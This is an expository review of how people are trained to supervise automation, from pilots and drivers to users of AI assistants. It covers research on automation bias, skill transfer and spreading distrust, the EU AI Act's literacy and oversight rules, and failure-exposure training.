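### Trained pilots and untrained drivers

Airlines first prepared pilots for automation by adding to the manual. A Boeing 727 operations manual had 342 pages in 1970, a typical one for the Boeing 757 had 1,500 in 1983, and a recent one for the Airbus A320 has about 2,700. Pilots still could not always predict what the automation would do next, and some relied mainly on warning systems to monitor the flight. In 1988, a crew that had been chatting before take-off forgot to set the wing flaps. The system that should have warned them was not working, and the crash killed 14 people.

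Researchers and pilots then worked together on what crews needed to know. Airlines began to teach pilots how the automation behaves, how it affects their attention, and how it changes the job of flying. Instructors gave "turn-it-off training" to pilots who trusted the automation over their own judgement. The crew member not at the controls, formerly called the "pilot not flying", became the "pilot monitoring" and had specific techniques to learn for that role.

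American crash statistics provide some evidence that this training works. Advanced autopilots spread to about half the airline fleet between 1983 and 1996, but the crash rate didn't fall. It fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were adding the new research to their courses. But airlines also installed better terrain-warning systems around that time, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the improvement came from training.

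Drivers get almost none of this training. Their instruction is usually some extra pages in an owner's manual, and Zhang et al. (2025) found that manufacturers' manuals are inconsistent in how they describe lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Depending on the manufacturer, a "lane-keeping" system may steer continuously, intervene only when the car leaves its lane, or just sound a warning. In one American survey, a fifth of drivers did not know whether their car had certain automated functions.

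The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that most drivers learn to use these systems mainly by trial and error. That works well enough for finding the right button, but it is a dangerous way to learn that adaptive cruise control may not react when the car in front swerves around a stationary vehicle. It also seems to be slow, since the foundation's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) found that new owners' knowledge of adaptive cruise control had improved only somewhat after six months with the technology.

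Drivers might accept training if it came with the car. In a 2025 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety project, people drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route and were offered training but not told to use it. Among those who could play short interactive lessons during the drive, more than 80% completed most or all of them. But these drivers knew they were in a study, and the researchers had chosen a quiet route with safe places for each lesson. The researchers also did not test whether the lessons worked.

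Zhang and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 60 people each. The first compared basic training with two extended versions, one that added questions with feedback and one that added advice on distraction and overtrust. The second compared videos with training in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. After training, participants drove a simulator through situations that the automation could not handle reliably.

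Every kind of training generally improved participants' knowledge, and feedback improved it most. No kind led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the automation off. A few groups reacted faster or steered better in some comparisons, but not consistently. Each group had only 15 to 20 people, too few to reveal a modest difference. Every participant also received some training, so the experiments didn't test how drivers decide without any.

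Still, drivers who know a system's limits may not act on them in traffic. In an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues that Zhang's team reviewed, information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. A driver may know that heavy rain interferes with lane-keeping and still fail to judge when the rain is heavy enough to matter. Pilots practise such decisions in a simulator, with an instructor who stops them when they get one wrong. Copying only the classroom part of pilot training would probably teach drivers more about the system without making them much safer.

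### Applying laboratory results to professionals

Much of the evidence on AI assistants comes from people who answer questions online for a few dollars. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, offer some evidence on whether these results apply to other people. Their meta-analysis covers experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents carry it out and update it as new studies appear, and by 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers.

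People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI.

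The strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether the person or the AI did better at the task alone. People gained a lot from AI when it was stronger, but when the person was stronger, the combination did not do much better than the person alone.

Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern, because both comparisons use the same unaided score. Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis of such predictors exploratory. They tested each predictor separately and did not correct for the number of tests.

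The meta-analysis also found that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms, tended to gain less from AI than other participants. This is a little surprising, since people with less task knowledge usually have more room to improve. Crowdworkers may put less effort into checking the AI's output, or researchers may give them tasks on which AI helps less. The meta-analysis can't separate these explanations.

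The two findings have opposite implications for professionals. Suppose an assistant scores 80% on a set of legal questions and raises online volunteers' scores from 50% to 70%. A specialist who scores 90% alone is already more accurate than the assistant, so she may gain nothing from it, or lose accuracy by accepting its mistakes. But she may also use it more carefully than the volunteers did. Her employer shouldn't expect her to gain 20 points, and can't tell from the volunteers' results whether she would gain at all.

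To make a better guess, the employer needs to know how the specialist and the assistant each perform alone on her kind of work. Testing the assistant is usually easy, because someone can run it on old cases with known answers. Yet only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone, which readers need to apply the results elsewhere.

The answer can also change even if the specialist doesn't. If next year's model scores 95% on the same questions, it will be stronger than she is. An experiment in which AI greatly helped weaker people may then be a better guide to her situation than a study of specialists with the old model. Her employer might also ask whether she should still have the final say on every question. People gained more in experiments where they and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this too may reflect other features of those experiments.

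Laboratory findings about how people make mistakes probably transfer to workplaces better than findings about the size of any gain. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, though they misled the most experienced less. Lawyers and engineers are probably susceptible too.

### When others can see who relies on AI

People in laboratory studies usually have no boss watching how often they follow the machine. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how being watched affects workers. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". Workers chose a category, then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the AI disagreed, they could keep their answer or switch.

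The job paid $10, and workers could be invited back to do the same task for $20. To help decide whom to invite, a human-resources specialist would rate the workers, considering only how accurate each would be next time with the same AI. Almog randomly assigned workers to three groups. In the first, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. In the second, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third was the same as the second, except that workers also knew Almog had assured her that they had strong records. This reassurance made no detectable difference, so he combined the two groups whose reliance on the AI was visible.

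| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's recommendation | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own accuracy | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The falls in switching and accuracy have strong statistical support. The fall in successful collaboration, the share of workers who beat the AI with its help, is less certain. With 150 workers in the private group and 299 in the others, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of 2.

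Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible rejected its answers more often, but the extra refusals were about as useful as random ones. When Almog took the results of workers whose reliance was private and cancelled 14% of their switches to the AI's answer at random, their gain from AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group. The visible group also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right.

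His explanation uses a simple rule. Let p be the worker's confidence in her own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. To be as accurate as possible, she should

switch if p ≤ κ

If she expects the evaluator to hold switching against her, she should instead

switch if p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for switching, measured in accuracy. Almog estimated such a penalty by having returning workers rate one another for money. One more percentage point of accuracy raised a rating by about 1 point, and one more percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, a worker who expected these ratings would switch only if she was less than 49% sure of her own answer. If she was 60% sure, she would knowingly keep an answer that was more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

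Workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose one strength to emphasise in their public feedback. When the feedback would also show whether they used the AI more than average, the share choosing confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8%.

Pride lowered workers' accuracy here because the AI was better than every worker. Copying it every time would have given 85% accuracy, more than either group achieved. With an aid as unreliable as the one in the mammogram experiment, the same reluctance to copy might have prevented some serious mistakes. Under the same rule, λ becomes negative if an employer rewards people for using AI, and at −0.1 a worker would give up answers she was 90% sure of. A manager who starts to track how often staff override an AI may therefore cause them to override it more or less often.

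### How engagement rises with the stakes

Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how much care a task deserves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, all from the ordinary chat website and so excluding coding agents. A language model sorted the tasks by whether mistakes could be undone, who would see them and how much harm they could do. Of the conversations with a task to rate, 56% involved one that had consequences for outsiders, was hard to undo or carried serious risks.

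Users engaged more when the stakes were higher. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial private tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes tasks, such as drafting contracts. The share of conversations in which users took the output as it was fell from 21% to 13%. Users asked for explanations in 21% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 11% of conversations one level of stakes lower.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of checking than it looks, because a contract takes longer to discuss than a birthday message even if nobody checks it. Requests for targeted corrections, which come closest to catching errors, did not rise steadily with the stakes and were most common, at 18%, for tasks of moderate importance within a team. Splitting the work into smaller steps, which makes each easier to check, also became slightly less common at the highest stakes.

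The labels are uncertain too. Shao and colleagues tested each instruction to the labelling model on only ten conversations. At first the model's labels matched their own 56% of the time, and they revised the instructions until all the labels matched. Because they revised and tested on the same conversations, the perfect match doesn't show how accurate the labels are on the other quarter of a million.

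The 13% who used high-stakes output unchanged are hard to interpret. Some may be experts who could see that the answer was right, and others may have edited it later outside the chat. In a cockpit, the airline's procedures, rather than the individual pilot, determine which checks the crew must make, and the second pilot notices if someone skips one.

### What the law requires of operators

The European Union's AI Act now has separate rules on AI literacy and human oversight. The literacy rule, Article 4, has applied since February 2025 to organisations that supply AI systems or use them at work. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know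 and what they will use the systems for. They do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

An employer can comply with Article 4 by offering a suitable course, even if some employees learn little from it. Article 4 does not cover private drivers, because it applies only to staff and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf.

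The oversight rules are stricter, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

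These rules do not apply yet. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many radiology aids have the later date because they count as medical devices. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate safety laws.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Evidence from workplaces supports the point about context. A supplier can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but it can't give a radiologist more time per image or stop a manager from judging staff by how often they override the system. Regulators could interpret "authority" and "support" in Article 26 to cover these working conditions.

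Pilot licensing is far more specific. In the EU, an airline captain needs a licence that requires at least 1,500 hours of flying and a separate qualification for the type of aircraft. To keep that qualification, she must be tested by an examiner every year, and the airline must also check her every six months. These tests include emergencies in a simulator. Article 26 requires "necessary competence" but doesn't set a minimum level, say who judges it, or give the result an expiry date.

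Regulators would struggle to license users of AI assistants the way they license pilots. An aircraft type stays much the same for decades, but the model behind an assistant may change before examiners finish designing a test for it. A hospital could still test its radiologists every year on old images with planted errors, using whatever AI aid it has at the time. Article 26 would allow a hospital to define competence this way but does not require it.

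## How skill carries over from one automated system to another

If skill with an old system carried over to the new one, employers would not have to retest everyone after a software update. According to the main account of transfer, which goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's experiments in the early 1900s, learning carries over to the extent that two tasks share parts. A pilot who can enter a route into one flight computer already knows most of what she needs for another that takes routes the same way.

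The shared parts can be surface details, such as the same button, label or order of steps, but they can also be principles. On many autopilots, for example, a mode can be "armed", meaning it is set to take over when certain conditions are met, or "engaged", meaning it is already controlling the aircraft. Two cockpits can both work this way without having a single button in common. If principles carry over as well as surface details, practice on one system can prepare people for more than close copies of it, and a pilot can prepare for a jet in a much cheaper aircraft.

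A familiar surface can also mislead, because it prompts the old response whether or not that response is still right.

| How the new situation looks | What the operator should do | Likely effect of earlier learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The same as before | Helps |
| Unfamiliar | The same in principle | Helps if the operator recognises the principle |
| Familiar | Something different | Misleads |
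| Unfamiliar | Something different | Little effect |

### From a small aircraft to a jet

To find out whether training carries over, an experimenter also has to test people who never had it. Casner (2003) did this for NASA in *Learning About Cockpit Automation*, with sixteen commercial pilots from local flight schools who averaged 1,106 flight hours. He randomly divided them into two groups of eight. One group read a textbook on cockpit automation and made five training flights in a small piston-engine aircraft with a GPS navigation computer, an autopilot and a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer. The other group did not take the course.

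All sixteen pilots then used a computer simulation of the automation in a jet airliner. They had never used this equipment and got no instruction or manual. Casner counted a task as completed only if the pilot needed no help, not even a gesture. The trained pilots completed 77% of the tasks and the untrained pilots 54%.

Pilots who took the course completed 77% of the tasks, but pilots who had not taken it still completed more than half, so the course accounts for only the 23-point difference. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 15 to 31 points, so the main result is fairly solid despite the small number of pilots.

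A third group, trained on the jet's own system, would have shown how much of the benefit of direct training the cheaper course provided:

share carried over = (score after other training − score without training) / (score after direct training − score without training)

Casner had no such group, but scores can't exceed 100%, so the share must be at least (77 − 54) / (100 − 54), or half. If direct training had brought pilots to 90%, the share would be 64%.

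Some of the jet's controls have labels that make the right action easy to guess. A pilot who has to open the index page, for example, can press the button marked INDEX without understanding the system. To see whether such labels explained the untrained pilots' 54%, Casner compared tasks that had them with tasks that did not. The untrained pilots did well with labels and poorly without them, which suggests that they were mostly guessing from the words on the buttons. The trained pilots did about equally well on both, so they must have known something that did not depend on the labels.

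Some of the trained pilots' advantage could come from recent practice at flying, because they had also just made five flights with the experimenter. But general practice should have helped with every task, and the two groups did equally well (75% each) at steering the jet by setting a heading.

The trained and untrained pilots differed most on tasks that required an understanding of the automation. One of the hardest was intercepting a course, in which the pilot leaves the planned route and sets up the autopilot to rejoin it. This requires understanding the difference between an armed mode and an engaged one. The trained pilots scored 75% on this procedure and the untrained pilots 25%. In an earlier study, just under 70% of airline pilots who had recently finished a course on the Boeing 737-300 could do it, even though they were tested on the equipment they had trained with. Casner scored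 procedures step by step, so his figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier one.

Casner thinks the trained pilots succeeded because the textbook taught them to ask "Where am I going?" and "How am I going to get there?" before any change of route. One pilot struggled with the intercept for about thirty seconds, said the two questions aloud, and then quickly worked out what to do.

Other procedures did not transfer. The trained pilots had little success with setting the aircraft's starting position or confirming changes to a route, because the small aircraft had no equivalent of either. The theory predicts this, but another failure is harder to explain. About half of the pilots got stuck on descending at a constant rate, although most of them had mastered an almost identical procedure in the small aircraft. Once they learned the first step, they could generally do the rest immediately.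 They had the knowledge but did not see that it applied, so skill sometimes fails to transfer even when a new task shares parts with an old one.

Casner also compared the pilots' scores with their total flight hours. The correlation was −0.36 in the trained group and 0.15 in the untrained group, and he concluded that flight hours are no substitute for training in automation. But correlations from eight people are very imprecise. The 95% intervals run from about −0.85 to 0.46 and from −0.62 to 0.77, so these figures alone can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. The untrained pilots' poor results on unlabelled tasks are better evidence, because these commercial pilots had not learned how the automation worked despite hundreds of hours of experience.

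The experiment has other limits. Casner designed the small-aircraft course to cover the same concepts as a course for jets, so an ordinary course might carry over less well. The pilots took the jet test at the end of the course, so the results don't show how much they would have remembered a year later. Nothing in the jet broke down or behaved unexpectedly, and pilots who can program a route may still be unable to handle an unexpected emergency. The test also took place in a simulation, which makes the experiment what Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, call "quasi-transfer". A "true transfer" experiment ends with a test in a real aircraft. The 26 studies they reviewed, all published since 2004, dealt mainly with training to proficiency, simulator motion, abnormal events and control tasks, and moving from one automated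 system to another was not a main theme.

*Impact of transition training on adapting to technically advanced aircraft*, a dissertation that surveyed newly trained pilots at a regional airline, seems to contradict Casner. Pilots who had first learned to fly with electronic displays did not feel significantly better able to adapt to advanced cockpits than those who had learned with traditional dials. The pilots were almost evenly divided on whether their earlier training had prepared them, yet most believed that the type of initial training makes a difference.

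The two results are compatible. Casner measured how well pilots performed the first time they used a new system, while the survey collected pilots' opinions after the airline's own training, which may have closed any early gap. Learning to fly with electronic displays also differs from taking a course on how automation works. Still, if every new pilot catches up during airline training, an earlier course is worthwhile for the airline only if it makes that training shorter or safer.

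### Learning how a device works

Casner's course taught principles and procedures together, so his experiment can't separate their effects. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) could separate them because it used a much simpler machine, a panel with a few switches, buttons and lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, including eight for when the device malfunctioned. Half learned the steps by rote. Before learning the steps, the other half were told that the panel controlled the weapons of the starship in *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram of how energy flowed from the ship through a booster and two accumulators to the weapons.

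The people who knew how the device worked learned each procedure 28% faster on average than the rote learners. Across three later tests, they responded correctly 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote learners. A week after training, they skipped unnecessary steps in 48% of the cases where they could, compared with 16% for the rote learners.

The explanation did not save time overall, because people took about 19 minutes to learn it and then saved less than 13 minutes on the ten procedures. An employer who needs staff to operate one simple machine in one fixed way might reasonably skip the explanation.

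The benefit was clearer when people had to work out the procedures for themselves. In a second experiment with ten people, the five who were given an explanation of how the device worked tried about 9 actions per malfunction on their first round, and the other five tried about 23. By their final rounds the two groups were equally efficient. All five people without the explanation, and two of the five with it, said at some point that the device seemed random or unreliable. An operator who does not understand a machine can easily mistake its normal behaviour for a fault, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust the machine.

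Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use that knowledge to infer what to do. Almost everyone can make a phone call without knowing how the network connects it, and a lecture on telephone exchanges would not help them do it better. Knowing how the device worked also caused some errors. People who had the explanation were more likely to decide wrongly that the weapons could not fire and give up without pressing the button. This accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the rote learners' errors.

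Everyone in these experiments used the same panel throughout, so the results show that understanding helps people deal with new problems on a familiar device, but not that it helps them with a new device. Casner's results with trained pilots provide evidence that it does. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for teaching principles as well as steps.

Practice with automation may also fail to prepare people to work without it. In *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (Blitch, 2012), students learned basic manoeuvres on a simulator of the Predator, a military drone. Half of them had help from automation on some manoeuvres in the middle part of their training. All the students then had to combine what they had learned to land the drone, which they had never practised. Those who had received help landed it less well.

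This fits the idea of shared parts, since the automation did some of the flying that the students would later need to do themselves. But it isn't evidence of negative transfer, because both groups had training and the helped students may still have landed the drone better than complete beginners would have. A comparison with an untrained group would be needed to tell whether training with help made students worse at landing or just improved them less than the other group's training did.

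### When old habits mislead

Someone who switches to a keyboard with the function keys in different places will press the wrong ones for a while. Pilots who regularly fly two types of aircraft could make the same kind of mistake, with worse consequences. Airlines like this arrangement, which they call mixed-fleet flying, because they can assign the same pilots to more flights.

Lyall and Wickens, in *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types*, tested a worst case in which a pilot flies only one type for six months and then flies the other without refresher training. They concentrated on procedures that differed between the two aircraft and on unusual situations, such as an engine failure or an abandoned landing, where they most expected old habits to interfere.

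Pilots did worse in only a small proportion of these situations, and they had more problems after the longer gap. Lyall and Wickens point out that the usual statistical standards would have hidden many of the differences they found. Their looser standard makes sense for a safety test, because missing a dangerous difference is much worse than checking a harmless one, but it also means that some of the differences may be due to chance. The two aircraft came from the same manufacturer and had much in common, so the results may be too optimistic for pilots who switch between manufacturers.

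The two aircraft types had different procedures for engine failure on take-off, which led to further differences in how pilots had to abandon a landing. Lyall and Wickens recommended making the procedures the same on both aircraft, which they expected to remove most of the variation in how pilots flew the manoeuvres. This is often better than more training, because pilots cannot confuse identical procedures. An airline that has to keep some differences needs to know which ones matter. *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying* (Lyall and New, 2005) describes how analysts prepared for pilots to fly both the Boeing 767-400 and the 777. They separated differences that could lead to critical errors, which needed further testing, from minor ones that the airline could deal with in its procedures and training.

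The crash of Asiana Flight 214 while landing at San Francisco suggests how larger differences between systems might cause errors. The captain had nearly 10,000 flight hours but was still training on the Boeing 777. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent roughly the previous decade flying the Airbus A320, whose automation controls speed and engine thrust very differently. Investigators examined whether his training for the switch had contributed to the crash. His case shows that an experienced pilot may have gained most of his flight hours on a different system, though a single accident can't show how often old habits cause errors.

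Switching between aircraft can also make it harder to recognise a wrong number. In 2009, the first officer of an Emirates flight leaving Melbourne entered the aircraft's take-off weight into a laptop as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The laptop calculated speeds and engine power for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and nobody in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway and hit a light and several antennas before it climbed away. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau noted that crews generally find it hard to tell whether take-off figures are reasonable, and that flying several variants seems to make this harder. A speed that would look clearly wrong on one variant may be normal on another, so pilots have less chance to learn what to expect.

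The same could happen to an office worker who uses several AI assistants. She might learn roughly how long a good summary from one assistant should be, or how many sources it usually cites, and notice when an answer falls short. If she switches among four assistants every day, she may no longer notice when an answer is unusual for one of them.

### How distrust spreads between components

People carry over expectations as well as skills. An operator who sees one component fail can reduce her trust in that component only, or in everything connected with it. Researchers call the first response component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust.

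Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe a series of experiments in which people monitored gauges with the help of automated aids. In the earliest, people flew a simulated drone and watched two gauges, each with its own aid. When one aid was unreliable, people also trusted the other one less, even if it was perfect. The effect persisted in later experiments with four and then eight gauges, where a single bad aid was only a small part of the system. False alarms damaged trust in the other aids more than missed problems did.

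Rice and colleagues then asked 94 people to rate their trust in the automation on an aircraft. Some of them first imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. These people had less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back screens. A similar experiment, in which 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, had the same result. Distrust spread most among people who said they felt negative about automation when it fails. Age, gender, education and knowledge of automation did not predict how far distrust spread.

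Passengers may have good reason to react this way, because an airline whose masks drop by mistake may have maintained the rest of the aircraft badly too. The scenarios gave no information about the other devices, so we can't tell whether the lower ratings were wrong. In the gauge experiments, however, the perfect aids remained perfect, so distrusting them was a mistake.

Distrust of one component does not always spread to others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes early experiments by Lee and Moray with a simulated pasteurisation plant. One of its three subsystems sometimes failed, and trust in that subsystem could fall without affecting trust in the other two. Researchers have since tried to stop distrust from spreading by making components easier to tell apart, with limited success. In one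 experiment, people used four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but one bad drone still reduced their trust in the others.

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated app to set the lights in four rooms. Some students had one voice assistant for the whole house, while others had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation always worked at first, then became only 60% reliable in one room. Students with a single assistant changed how much they trusted the automation in all four rooms, while those with four assistants lost trust only in the room with the fault.

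In both groups, students used the automation less only in the room where it had become unreliable. In Lee and See's terms, the single voice changed the trust students reported but not their reliance. However, a light set to the wrong brightness is easy to spot, and each student got feedback after every trial. When people can't see which component failed, they may find it harder to reduce their reliance on that component alone.

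Most AI assistants use the same name and chat window for arithmetic, legal questions and summarising documents, although the assistant may be much better at one of these than at another. A user who catches it inventing a legal case may then stop using it for summaries, which it does well.

### From one AI model to the next

There is little direct evidence on whether habits people learn with one AI model help or mislead them with the next. ChatBench gave each person only one model. Anthropic's longer-standing users and METR's returning developers, who had probably used earlier models, did better than newcomers, but practice may not be the reason.

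General habits, such as explaining the background to a request or forming one's own view first, should carry over to a new model better than knowledge of how one model fails. Habits that compensate for a particular weakness can become outdated. A developer who learned to split every job into tiny pieces because an old agent kept losing track may waste time doing the same with a new one.

Outdated knowledge of a system can be worse than no knowledge. Suppose an analyst receives 100 calculations and 100 citations a week from an AI assistant, has time to check half of these items, and finds every error in the ones she checks. She has learned that the assistant is bad at arithmetic, so she checks all the calculations.

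| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculations | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong citations | 4 | 10 |
| All errors | 24 | 12 |
| Errors she catches by checking calculations | 20 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 10 |

The new model makes half as many errors as the old one, but she misses more than twice as many as before. If she had known nothing about the old model and checked outputs at random, she would have caught about six of the twelve errors, three times as many as she catches with her old habit. After an update, she would do better to check some outputs of every kind until she knows where the new errors are.

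These numbers are invented, and a real update may barely change the pattern of errors. Researchers could adapt Casner's design to find out how often old habits mislead people. One group would practise with one model and learn which of its answers were wrong, while a second group did the same tasks without AI. Both would then use a different model. Some of its wrong answers should come with a visible clue, such as a warning that the model is unsure, and others should have none. If people did well only on the answers with clues, that would suggest, as with the cockpit labels, that they had learned to follow hints without understanding when a model is likely to be wrong.

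### Leading people and leading AI agents

Directing several AI agents looks somewhat like managing a team, so people who are good at one might be good at the other. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested this with 249 people, who each led six groups of human followers in one session and six groups of AI agents running on GPT-4o in another. The sessions were a day or two apart, and about half of the leaders worked with people first.

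Each group had to solve a puzzle, such as diagnosing a broken machine. The leader and three followers each had some of the clues, but no one had enough to solve it alone. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, put the clues together before time ran out, and divide 100% among five possible answers. Weidmann and colleagues repeatedly assigned human followers to leaders at random, so one lucky draw of a good team could not explain why a leader's groups kept doing well.

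Leaders' scores with AI agents and with people had a correlation of 0.67. If we pick two leaders at random, the one who did better with the agents would also have done better with people about 73% of the time. Six puzzles measure anyone's skill imperfectly, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers can correct for this with the formula

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

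where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The corrected correlation was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.88.

Some of this overlap comes from abilities that help with any followers but have little to do with leading them. When Weidmann and colleagues accounted for typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving similar puzzles alone, the corrected correlation fell to 0.69, which is still high. Successful leaders of both kinds of group asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversations, but writing more words did not help with either kind.

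Leaders who used more positive emotional language did better with people, but such language made no clear difference with AI agents. Some leaders reported that strong human followers were better to work with, because they filtered information and sometimes suggested how to approach the puzzle. A manager who gets results mainly by keeping a team motivated may therefore have less of an advantage with agents than one who asks good questions.

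The correlation is strong partly because the two tasks were nearly the same. The agents had the same role as the human followers and worked from similar instructions, and the puzzles had the same structure. Leaders did not have to review a long piece of work or stop an agent from deleting the wrong file, and asking good questions is not enough to find a subtle error in 500 lines of code. Anthropic found that people outside software succeeded with Claude Code almost as often as programmers, which suggests that some of the skill of directing an agent comes from outside programming, although knowledge of the subject could explain this just as well as experience managing people could.

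A correlation also does not show that learning transfers, because the same people may have been good at both tasks before the experiment began. A course in leading people might do nothing for anyone's work with AI. Weidmann and colleagues alternated the order of the two sessions to keep practice from distorting the results, but a similar design could also measure the effect of practice. If leaders who had already worked with people did better with AI agents than leaders who started with the agents, some of what they learned in the first session must have carried over.

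## Training that shows operators the automation failing

A pilot can learn a new flight computer faster if it shares principles with her old one, but she can't learn from failures she never encounters. In failure-exposure training, trainees practice with automation that is deliberately made to fail. In a control-room exercise, for example, an instructor might have the automation give a wrong diagnosis and tell the trainee afterwards if she missed it.

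### How reliable automation weakens checking

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a loop that makes such training seem necessary. Correct outputs raise an operator's trust in an aid, and as her trust rises, she puts less effort into checking. With a good aid, checking less usually has no bad consequences, so she learns to check even less. Noticing a failure lowers her trust and makes her check more.

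Less checking also means that she notices fewer failures, and the errors she overlooks only add to her trust.

Even an operator who checks everything may wait a long time for a failure. If an aid is right with probability r each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is

P(no failure) = rⁿ

| How often the aid is right | Operators who see no failure in 50 uses | Uses before 95% of operators have seen one |
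|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

With an aid that is right 99% of the time, about 60% of operators see no failure in their first 50 uses. If they check only half of the outputs, the share who notice no failure rises to about 78%. Fifty correct outputs in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because about one user in 22 would see the same record with an aid that is wrong 6% of the time.

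The formula assumes that failures are spread evenly. In practice, an aid may fail mostly on one kind of case, so some operators would see several failures early and others would see none for years.

Operators of the most reliable systems learn almost nothing about failure from experience. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on attention and automation, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors. At that rate, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in her career has about a one in 500 chance of seeing a failure.

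### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has tested failure-exposure training with a simulation called AutoCAMS. Participants supervise a spacecraft's life-support system, which controls oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve. An aid raises the alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. The participant then orders a repair, which takes a minute, and controls the affected part by hand in the meantime. If the repair was wrong, the fault remains.

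Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking the aid competes with other work. They have to click to see a tank level, gas flow or graph, which then appears for ten seconds, and the computer records these clicks. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to confirm.

In the group's first experiment on training, 24 people learned to use the aid. The experimenters warned them all that it could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

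Manzey and colleagues report that when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it, most of them without opening the readings they needed to verify it. Because only five people made this mistake, the experiment is much better evidence that seeing the automation fail in training increases checking than that it prevents mistakes.

The additional checking also occurred only when the aid gave a diagnosis. While the aid reported no fault, participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training looked at the system no more than the others did. They had apparently learned to question the aid's diagnoses, but not to look for faults it didn't report.

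### Faults that the aid misses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the reverse, an aid that missed faults during training. They used almost the same simulation and analysed the results of 23 engineering students. They told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check the system. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students and missed two of the ten for the others. The experimenters gave this second group feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about both misses.

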